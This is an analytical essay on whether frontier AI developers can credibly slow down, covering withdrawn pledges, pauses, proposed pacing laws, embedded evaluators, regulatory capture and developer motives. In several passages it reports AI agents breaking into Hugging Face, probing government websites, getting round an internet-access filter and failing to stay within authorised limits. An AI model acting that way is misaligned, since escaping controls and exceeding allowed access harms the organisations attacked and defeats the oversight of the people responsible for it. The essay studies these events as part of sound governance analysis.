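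Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. He still thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes later agreements harder to reach, both between developers and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments. Mowshowitz's point about trust would hold even if Karnofsky is right that the old pledge was unwise. Companies in an assurance game have to estimate how likely a rival is to keep its word, and a withdrawn pledge gives them a reason to lower that estimate.

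Anthropic continued to show restraint after withdrawing the pledge. It had its first Mythos-class models that same month and kept them from general release until June, though no rule required rivals to do the same. But a company that decides case by case is harder to predict. Its rivals find out only afterwards that it held back, when it is too late to plan around it.

### Asking for a brake that everyone shares

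By June 2026 Anthropic wanted developers to build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A day before Anthropic's call, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI also wanted an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder, but neither company was offering to slow down by itself.

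In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers took a similar position in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

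The signatories gave up nothing by signing, and they asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. The pressure they described is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, since a company in either would be reluctant to slow down alone. Some signatories went further in personal comments published with the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. He also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

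Schulman's reason is a good one in an assurance game. Chief scientists at several rival companies now know that their counterparts see the same danger. But they still can't be sure what a rival company will do, because scientists don't usually have the final say over a release.

### Stopping after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security, its president Greg Brockman said in an interview covered by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.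 GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, six days after the large run resumed.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. At the end of the month Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

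Anthropic also stopped some work after its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Restraint after an incident is weaker evidence of what a company would do for safety's sake. Once an attack is public, a company that carries on as before risks lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers, so even one that cares only about profit may pause to protect its profits. An incident also makes the reason for a pause easier to check, because the victim can confirm what happened. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. But a company that waits until someone is harmed would act too late if the first serious incident were a catastrophe.

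The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra falls somewhere in between. OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached the public, but days after an agent had escaped its controls and while the company was under close scrutiny. In November, Altman and Brockman described the September pause as a decision to do safety and security work. NDTV Profit's account of their post does not include the incident that preceded the pause or the date the pause ended.

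### The September agreement and the releases that followed

Amodei's essay of 12 September came between these two pauses. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators; the other two steps needed governments.

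The rivals who endorsed the essay promised even less, and none of them named a model he would delay. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through, according to Berkowitz. Musk simply wrote that Amodei was right.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord can't be enforced in court and doesn't require developers to slow down, though it may make them easier to inspect.

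Meanwhile the companies kept competing. On 19 September Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its stock market listing to counter OpenAI's momentum. Astra accounted for about 13% of business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The story, carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), relies on three unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. One source said Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of its decision.

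The report supports only the claim that competition was influencing the timing, because the sources did not say that Anthropic had moved up a date it had already set. Reuters did not name the model, which could have been Claude Opus 5.5, released three days later, or Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

A *Washington Post* report, cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Those releases don't quite contradict Amodei's essay, which asked developers to slow the rate at which they improve models. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before he published it. There were also some public signs of a slower pace in the two months after the essay. OpenAI paused training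 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic mentioned a training delay in its October prospectus. But Anthropic still released several new models in that time.

### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic's clearest act of restraint was to delay pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Amodei described the delay in his second essay, on 30 November, and said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers' leads are so small, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

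Some headlines confused the delay in training with a separate decision to pause releases. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full use of one inside the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay in training let it move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those transfers may be a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, because skilled researchers are scarce and the first group moved indefinitely.

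Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a smaller step that exempts research on alignment, security and safety. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. That is very roughly one every six weeks. If each model advanced the frontier and all capability research stopped while the company waited, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle to eight weeks and slow the pace by about a quarter. A 60-day wait would slow it by about 59%, and a 90-day wait by about 68%. The real effects would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

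The wait is one of five parts of the law Amodei wants. The others are risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and a power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect a company from lawsuits.

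In private, Anthropic had proposed a much weaker law than the one Amodei's essay describes. A draft bill that the company had been showing to legislators leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Tech Trenches. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, but after criticism, one of Anthropic's policy leads said the company would revise that provision. Amodei named no sponsor or bill text for the speed limit, so it is unclear which version Anthropic would use its influence to support.

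OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman suggested limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, with limits that could loosen as safety improves. They also suggested that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. The first threshold would mainly concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. The proposal followed a 22 November essay in which Pachocki called for shared measures of progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

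The post specifies no number, timeline or enforcer, as Tech Trenches pointed out. OpenAI favours perplexity, the text-prediction measure, as a basis for the thresholds. Companies could compare their scores only if they all tested on the same text and none had trained on it. Altman and Brockman conceded that interpreting shared standards would need "some degree of judgment", according to Mint, so one company could believe it has kept an agreement while its rival believes it has not.

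The table compares the main cases in which a company gave something up.

| Case | What it gave up | What prompted it | What outsiders could check | What rivals did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude model, 2022 | Probably the lead in consumer AI | Fear of starting a race | Very little at the time | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Until March 2023 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | A prompt release | A warning from safety staff | Nothing until the press reported it | No known response | Almost a week |
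| Mythos, 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | The model's skill at cyberattacks | The later general release, but not the February start | A Chinese model nearly caught up by October | About four months |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training and engineering work | The attack on Hugging Face | The attack, but not the pause | No known response | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Work on its most capable models | Agents getting past their controls | Little beyond OpenAI's account | Anthropic released new models in November | End date unclear |
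| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Poor results in internal tests | Only that it did not come out | Anthropic released new models in November | Open-ended |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks, and staff time | No incident, according to Amodei | Not the dates | OpenAI published its own proposal | At least until January 2027 |

Most of these delays lasted between a week and four months, about as long as the leads that American developers have over one another. No company in the table permanently gave up its place at the frontier. There is no clear case of a rival delaying in response to another company's delay, although rivals did copy the promise to admit evaluators.

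### How fast Anthropic was going

Anthropic's delay looks different in light of METR's finding, published on 5 November, that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, they thought the true figure for capability on well-specified tasks might be between 1.3 and 3.

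METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but had little confidence in that number. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used the models as assistants and did not leave them to work alone. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may also exaggerate progress, because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

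At double its earlier rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in three months. Amodei could fairly say that the delay is therefore a larger sacrifice than it sounds. Critics could reply that it offsets only a small part of the company's gain over the previous year, when it made roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. METR's investigation ended before the delay could have had much effect, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

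It casts doubt on how much the September essay changed inside the company in the first seven weeks after publication. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident about that. Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own scaling policy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. If Cotra is right, that analysis will be an early test of what the policy still requires now that the pledge to pause is gone.

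### What an outsider can check

A delay is hard for outsiders to verify. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capability and which as safety, and it has not promised to publish a record of which projects used a new model.

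In 2023 OpenAI suggested that an international authority could track the computing power and energy that developers use. This physical evidence would help outsiders detect a very large training run at a site where nobody had declared one. It would be less useful for confirming a six-week delay, because a developer can use the same chips for experiments or for serving customers while it waits, with about the same electricity use.

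Embedded evaluators with enough access could answer more of these questions. They could see the training schedule before and after a change, and check which jobs ran on which chips and whether anyone used a new model for capability research during the 14 days. METR's investigation suggests that developers can arrange such access. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and let METR interview staff.

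Outside reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still invited METR back, which suggests that it wanted more than praise.

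But even an evaluator who sees everything can't be sure why a company waited. Anthropic might have delayed training for security, or because it needed the staff or chips elsewhere, and the records could look similar in each case. Evaluators also may not get the access they were promised, and they can't stop a training run unless someone gives them that power. Mowshowitz thinks the written risk reports Amodei wants would be easy for a determined developer to game, and he sees evaluators as only a partial remedy.

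Evaluators also face limits on what they may publish. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's November report, and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR admitted readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

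His reason is plausible, but it creates a problem for conditional restraint. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether Anthropic has done so, but rivals are the last people Anthropic wants to show its research to. Evaluators could partly solve this by publishing only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a company began a training run above a given size before a given date. Rivals would then learn whether the company had kept its word without learning how it trains its models. For this to work, each leading developer would have to admit evaluators the others trusted, and they would all have to agree on the questions beforehand.

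## Whether it matters that developers are greedy or well-meaning

Records can show that a company delayed a model without showing why. People still argue about developers' motives and conclude from them that only laws will work, that a good company can restrain itself, or that nobody is at fault. Whether those conclusions follow depends partly on how we would expect developers to behave under each account of their motives.

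### Three explanations of the race

The simplest explanation is that developers race because they want money and power. The New Republic takes roughly this view of Amodei and Altman, describing them as executives with a financial interest in rules that preserve their business.

A more flattering explanation, which can be called "safer hands," is that developers race because they believe the world is safer if they win. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic called its work "a calculated bet" and said that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

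The trap explanation is that competition leaves developers no good choice, whatever their motives. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reasoned this way when he defended dropping the company's pledge to pause.

One person can have all three reasons at once. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at Anthropic three years earlier. The three reasons still predict different conduct in some situations.

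| Situation | Self-interest | Safer hands | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company asks for regulation | It wants rules that cost its rivals more | It wants careless rivals to meet its standards | It wants everyone to slow down together |
| Restraint is costly and outsiders would never know | It carries on, unless it fears a loss of its own | It holds back if it can keep its lead | It holds back if rivals can't take advantage |
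| It gains a long lead | It sells more or extends the lead | It spends part of the lead on safety | It slows down, because the pressure has eased |
| Rivals offer a joint slowdown that everyone can verify | It accepts if the deal pays | It hesitates if a careless rival would draw level | It accepts |

A developer might ask for the same regulation under any of the three explanations. A law that requires safety tests raises costs for small competitors, makes careless developers run tests, and removes the disadvantage of testing when competitors don't. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies may also back narrow rules to prevent bolder ones. It noted that OpenAI tended to ask for regulation of future or very capable models, which would leave out the products the company was already selling.

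### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a dominant company influences the rules so much that they protect established companies instead of the public or competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market.

When regulation favors large developers, it is usually because of fixed costs. If a law required tests costing $10 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in summer 2026, would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on them. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend half of its revenue.

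David Sacks has made this charge for over a year. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that losing control of AI and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic was exaggerating them: "I think that there is an agenda here that people should be concerned about." That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to him, quotes both remarks. In August 2026 he called the idea of a testing body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in America. When Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Sacks objected that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of his proposals but companies making many small custom models could not.

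Amodei replies that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. In an August post on X, he pointed out that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a threshold he gave as $500 million. He also said Anthropic had argued for stricter tests on frontier models than on others. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) sides with Amodei. Kahn concedes that restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

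An exemption like SB 53's would remove the whole cost from the start-up in the example. It would do less for a company above the threshold but well behind the leaders. Whether a law protects Anthropic therefore depends on who has to comply and at what cost, which anyone can check in the text without knowing what Amodei wants. On that basis, Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which made it hard for the government to halt a model, deserves more suspicion than SB 53.

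Sacks widened the charge in his September 2026 challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), they should "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Both companies could face large lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers prefer predictable models. Sacks offered them goodwill for slowing down, but his reasoning can only count against their motives, since it treats slowing down as protecting profits and refusing to do so as seeking regulatory capture.

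Other critics see the calls for a slowdown as a strategic retreat. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026; first published by The Conversation) lists ways leading developers might benefit. A slowdown could delay stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and expensive safety standards could hold back smaller competitors. Developers could also concentrate on profits, and would have a convenient excuse if their models stopped improving. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes the last suggestion unlikely, at least for that company. The other benefits are real, but a sincere company would receive them too.

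### A company sure of its own goodness

The Week's *Anthropic* collects the views of several journalists who think Anthropic's staff are sincere and find that worrying. Jasmine Sun of *The New York Times* writes that Amodei is convinced that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post* writes that employees believe they know what is best for the world. A former employee told her that many of them therefore think gaining more power is the responsible thing for the company to do.

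Other commentators take the warnings largely at face value. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei is protecting his market position and thinks he feels obliged to describe what he expects. An Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan notes that most businesses have fought limits on competition, while Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for them, and concludes, "Maybe we should believe them." But companies sometimes ask for limits that favour them, which is Sacks's complaint.

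Karpf thinks nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally. Readers who already consider Amodei responsible will see responsible leadership in it, and those who consider him a huckster will see more huckstering. If Karpf is right, essays by Amodei or anyone else can do little to settle the dispute.

### If developers are greedy

A company that cares only about profit will still hold back when racing would cost it more than it gains, so law is not the only thing that can restrain greedy developers. Sacks's point about lawsuits and customers is an example, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, purely commercial companies can have reason to slow down. But such a company considers only its own losses, not the much larger ones that a disaster could cause the public. Amodei also argues that liability is not enough and wants regulation as well.

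The case for law holds even if developers mean well, because a well-meaning developer that can't trust its rivals needs an enforceable rule as much as a greedy one does. People who distrust the companies also disagree about what the law should be. Sacks suspects their motives and wants fewer rules. Noah (2026) is also suspicious, but concludes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that regulation is necessary and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it.

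### If developers are conscientious

Good intentions don't ensure that developers will restrain themselves, because well-meaning people can still have poor judgement. A company that cares about the public but overrates its own safety methods may race harder because it cares, as in the payoff example. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei has to believe skilled, careful work can make the risks acceptable, or Anthropic's strategy would make no sense. Needing to believe this gives even an honest person a reason not to look too hard for evidence against it.

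Good intentions may also weaken under commercial pressure. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic adopted its pledge to pause when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and dropped it at $380 billion. The newsletter doesn't claim the rising valuation caused the change. It says Kaplan's reasoning was sound and nobody had to lie, and calls that more troubling than a lie. In The Week's digest, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg recalls that after Facebook's 2012 stock market listing, Mark Zuckerberg kept talking about its mission of connecting people while introducing harmful ways to keep them scrolling.

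Amodei doesn't claim that good intentions are enough. Fortune reports that when a CBS interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." In his November essay he wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Anyone who believes he is conscientious therefore has reason to take his request for outside control seriously.

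### If developers are trapped

As Parfit's cases suggested, a company that would stop if its rivals did has a better excuse for racing than one that wouldn't. But even if every developer is trapped in the race, that excuses each of them only for what competition made unavoidable. A company can't blame competition for skipping a test that would have taken a day, even if competition might explain why it didn't stop for a year.

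How far competitive pressure excuses a developer also depends on who created the pressure. Developers create some of that pressure themselves when they choose how much computing to buy on the promise of future growth, what to promise investors, and which laws to support with testimony, draft bills and political spending. But no single developer decided that rivals would exist or that they could learn from each other's discoveries. Similarly, in criminal law, a person who joins a violent gang generally can't plead its threats as an excuse for a crime it later forces them to commit, because they accepted that danger by joining. A developer that entered the race knowing the pressure it would face has a weaker excuse than one that had no say in entering.

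A company can therefore use the rules of competition as an excuse to the extent that it has tried to change them. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation with no federal law to replace it, and he says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. A year later, the company privately circulated a bill that would also have overridden some state laws.

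Sacks denies that there is a trap. He told Amodei and Altman "You guys are the frontier" and said their two companies had a duopoly, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But in the same post he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, had to be suspended so they could "form a cartel". If he means that each company should slow down separately, each would still fear being the only one to do so. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Asking for that support is a reasonable response to a trap, though a company seeking a cartel would ask for the same thing.

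### How the judgement affects restraint

Beliefs about developers' motives, even mistaken ones, can affect how much restraint is possible. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar in *Pacing the Frontier* that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will too. A rival that thinks Amodei wants to preserve Anthropic's lead will expect him to break any agreement that no longer protects it. The same feature reports that China's foreign ministry called the proposed slowdown "fearmongering". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, which gave Beijing some reason to think the proposal was aimed at China.

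Developers need their employees, so employees' views matter. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, fearing that he was moving too fast to be safe, but rehired him within days after staff threatened to leave in large numbers. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026) tell this story as a warning to Anthropic in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*. Staff can defeat an attempt at restraint when they trust an executive, or demand more restraint when they lose that trust. According to Axios, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed by late November 2026 that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

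Customers can reward a company for seeming principled. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its ethical restrictions on military use or lose a $200 million contract and face blacklisting. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out the threat. Claude then reached first place in Apple's App Store and uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295%, according to Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*. The newsletter had recommended Anthropic as proof that responsible AI could be profitable, but the article expresses disappointment that the company's products got worse without notice and that the US military kept using Claude through a contractor. A good reputation may therefore make each lapse more damaging, which gives even a greedy company a reason to behave well while customers can see it.

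Legislators have responded to Anthropic's requests in opposite ways. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" and promoted the bill he and Sanders had written to ban superintelligence. Sacks's suspicion gives Republicans a reason to reject even modest rules. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects legislation to become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it. The charge of regulatory capture may therefore have more effect on what kind of law passes than on whether any developer slows down.

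### What psychologists have found

People in conflict tend to misread each other's motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why each side took part in their conflict. People tended to say that their own side acted more out of love for its members than hatred of its opponents, and that the other side acted more out of hatred than love. In one of the five studies, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately, and the bias shrank.

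The misreading seems to be worse among people who feel threatened. In the two studies reported in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, people who felt more threatened by the other group rated its motives lower but rated their own group's motives no differently. The studies measured how threatened people felt but did not vary it, so they can't show that threat caused the harsher judgement.

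A biased judgement can still be partly correct. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* describes games in which football fans, and later political party supporters, could keep their money, help their own group or harm a rival group. Hostility did motivate some of them, depending on how strong the enmity was and whether the conflict was about morality.

These experiments are most relevant to the mutual suspicion between the United States and China, where the groups are large and each feels threatened. They are less relevant to rival companies, whose executives often know each other and may have worked together. The experiments were also about love and hate, while the argument about AI developers is about greed and conscience. The results are a reason to doubt confident judgments about a rival's motives, but they can't show that Sacks or Amodei is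 wrong.

People who think well of themselves may be at risk of moral licensing, in which doing something good makes a person feel free to behave worse afterwards. In experiments by Monin and Miller (2001), people who had first had a chance to show they were not prejudiced were more willing to express a preference that looked prejudiced. A developer might similarly feel that its safety research entitles it to race its competitors.

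The moral licensing effect is small and may not exist. *Licensing via Credentials*, a replication of Monin and Miller's work, reviews earlier analyses that pooled many experiments and estimated the effect at 0.18 to 0.32, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. Journals are more likely to publish positive results. One method of correcting for this gave an estimate of 0.18, and another gave −0.05, or no effect. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* cites a more recent pooled estimate of 0.11, and its own analysis found a larger effect when other people were watching.

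That last result makes licensing slightly more plausible for companies, which usually announce their good deeds. Some evidence also suggests that people feel licensed by the good behaviour of others in their group, so an employee might feel licensed by an employer's reputation. But these studies mostly tested individuals making a single choice in a short experiment. A release decision at a frontier developer involves months of meetings, written policies and large amounts of money, so licensing can explain very little of it.

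Psychologists and economists have also asked whether rewards and penalties weaken people's willingness to do the right thing, an effect called crowding out. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* cites a study in which about 50% of people accepted a nuclear waste site near them, but only about 25% did when offered compensation. In another study, parents picked up their children late from day care more often after the centres introduced a fine, and kept doing so after the fine ended. If companies treated a fine for breaking a speed limit on AI development as the price of going faster, they might also ignore the limit when they could afford the fine.

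But incentives often work. *Self-Reported Voluntary Blame-Taking* mentions large field experiments in which lottery tickets and gift cards attracted more blood donors. *Do incentives undermine intrinsic motivation?* found that intrinsic motivation rose among people living with HIV in Tanzania during a programme that paid incentives. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* cites evidence that incentives undermine helpful behaviour only when they are offered in public.

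Crowding out is a weak argument against regulating AI developers. The day-care fine put a price on something parents had seen as an obligation, whereas developers already earn a great deal by racing. A rule that lets a regulator block a model also can't become a price, because the company can't pay to break it. Crowding out may matter more for employees who joined to make AI safe and now own valuable shares, although none of these studies examined such employees.

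### Tests that could separate the motives

An action is evidence of a motive only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose someone thinks self-interest and the trap are equally likely explanations. If a trapped company would be three times as likely as a self-interested one to take an action, seeing a company take it should raise their confidence in the trap from 50% to 75%. An action that both kinds of company are equally likely to take should leave it at 50%.

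*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, from his October 2026 dispute with Amodei. They include designing its own chips, making computing deals worth $500 billion and spending heavily to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business, and they reveal little about the company's motives because any company trying to stay at the frontier would do them. Calvin also listed Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which best fits the explanation that developers compete because they believe AI is safer in their hands. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

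Amodei answered with his own list of actions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological weapons, the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that circumstances partly forced some of the decisions. Except as publicity, giving away stock is hard to explain as a commercial decision. Refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies is more ambiguous, since it also keeps Anthropic's technology from competitors.

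Sacrifices a company makes when nobody is watching are better evidence of its motives, because it can't expect any credit for them. One example is Anthropic's week-long delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which the public learned of only from later press reports. Such cases are rare by their nature, and those that become public may be the ones a company is happy for people to know about. Evaluators embedded in a company could make the sample fairer by also recording when it decided not to wait.

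A company's private conduct can also count against it, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill does. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a safety framework separate from its voluntary policy. Calvin says this framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei says the company needs flexibility, which is a fair reason to keep some details out of a legal document. But a large gap between what a developer promises voluntarily and what it will let a regulator enforce suggests that it wants to be able to change its mind.

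A sacrifice that later brings in customers is harder to interpret. The Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of the $30 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was approaching by April, though blacklisting threatened to cost more. If the company expected its refusal to win so many new users, the refusal was partly good marketing. Eadicicco and Goldman recall that Apple was heavily criticized for refusing to help investigators unlock a terrorist's iPhone after the San Bernardino attack of December 2015, and later made privacy part of its brand. Records of what executives expected at the time would be better evidence of their motives than the outcome of the decision.

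Seeing how a developer uses a long lead would help distinguish self-interest from the other explanations. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic may never be far enough ahead to carry out the plan, and outsiders may never learn whether it would have done so.

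A conditional offer would test more directly whether competition traps developers. A developer could promise to delay a named model if named rivals delayed theirs and admitted the same evaluators. A trapped company would want the deal, while one that believed it would handle AI more safely might object to letting a careless rival catch up. A developer risks little by making an offer its rivals are sure to refuse, so its actions after they accepted would be better evidence.

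## What investors owe, and what they can change

A developer that offers to delay a model is also offering to delay its investors' returns. Whether the investors would object, and whether their objection would matter, depends on their ties to the company.

### What each kind of financier can do

Founder-owners have the most control. Besides their special share, Anthropic's seven founders each own ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express. The special and ordinary shares together give the founders about 61%. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at the offer price of $83, and kept shares worth roughly $25 billion at the closing price on 30 November. A 10% fall in the price would cost each founder about $2.5 billion on paper.

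Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, The Straits Times reported, so they have less to gain personally from racing. But a founder who cares about those charities still wants the shares to be worth more. Dubach (2026) also points out in *Two Anthropics* that the pledge is personal and does not formally constrain how the founders run the company.

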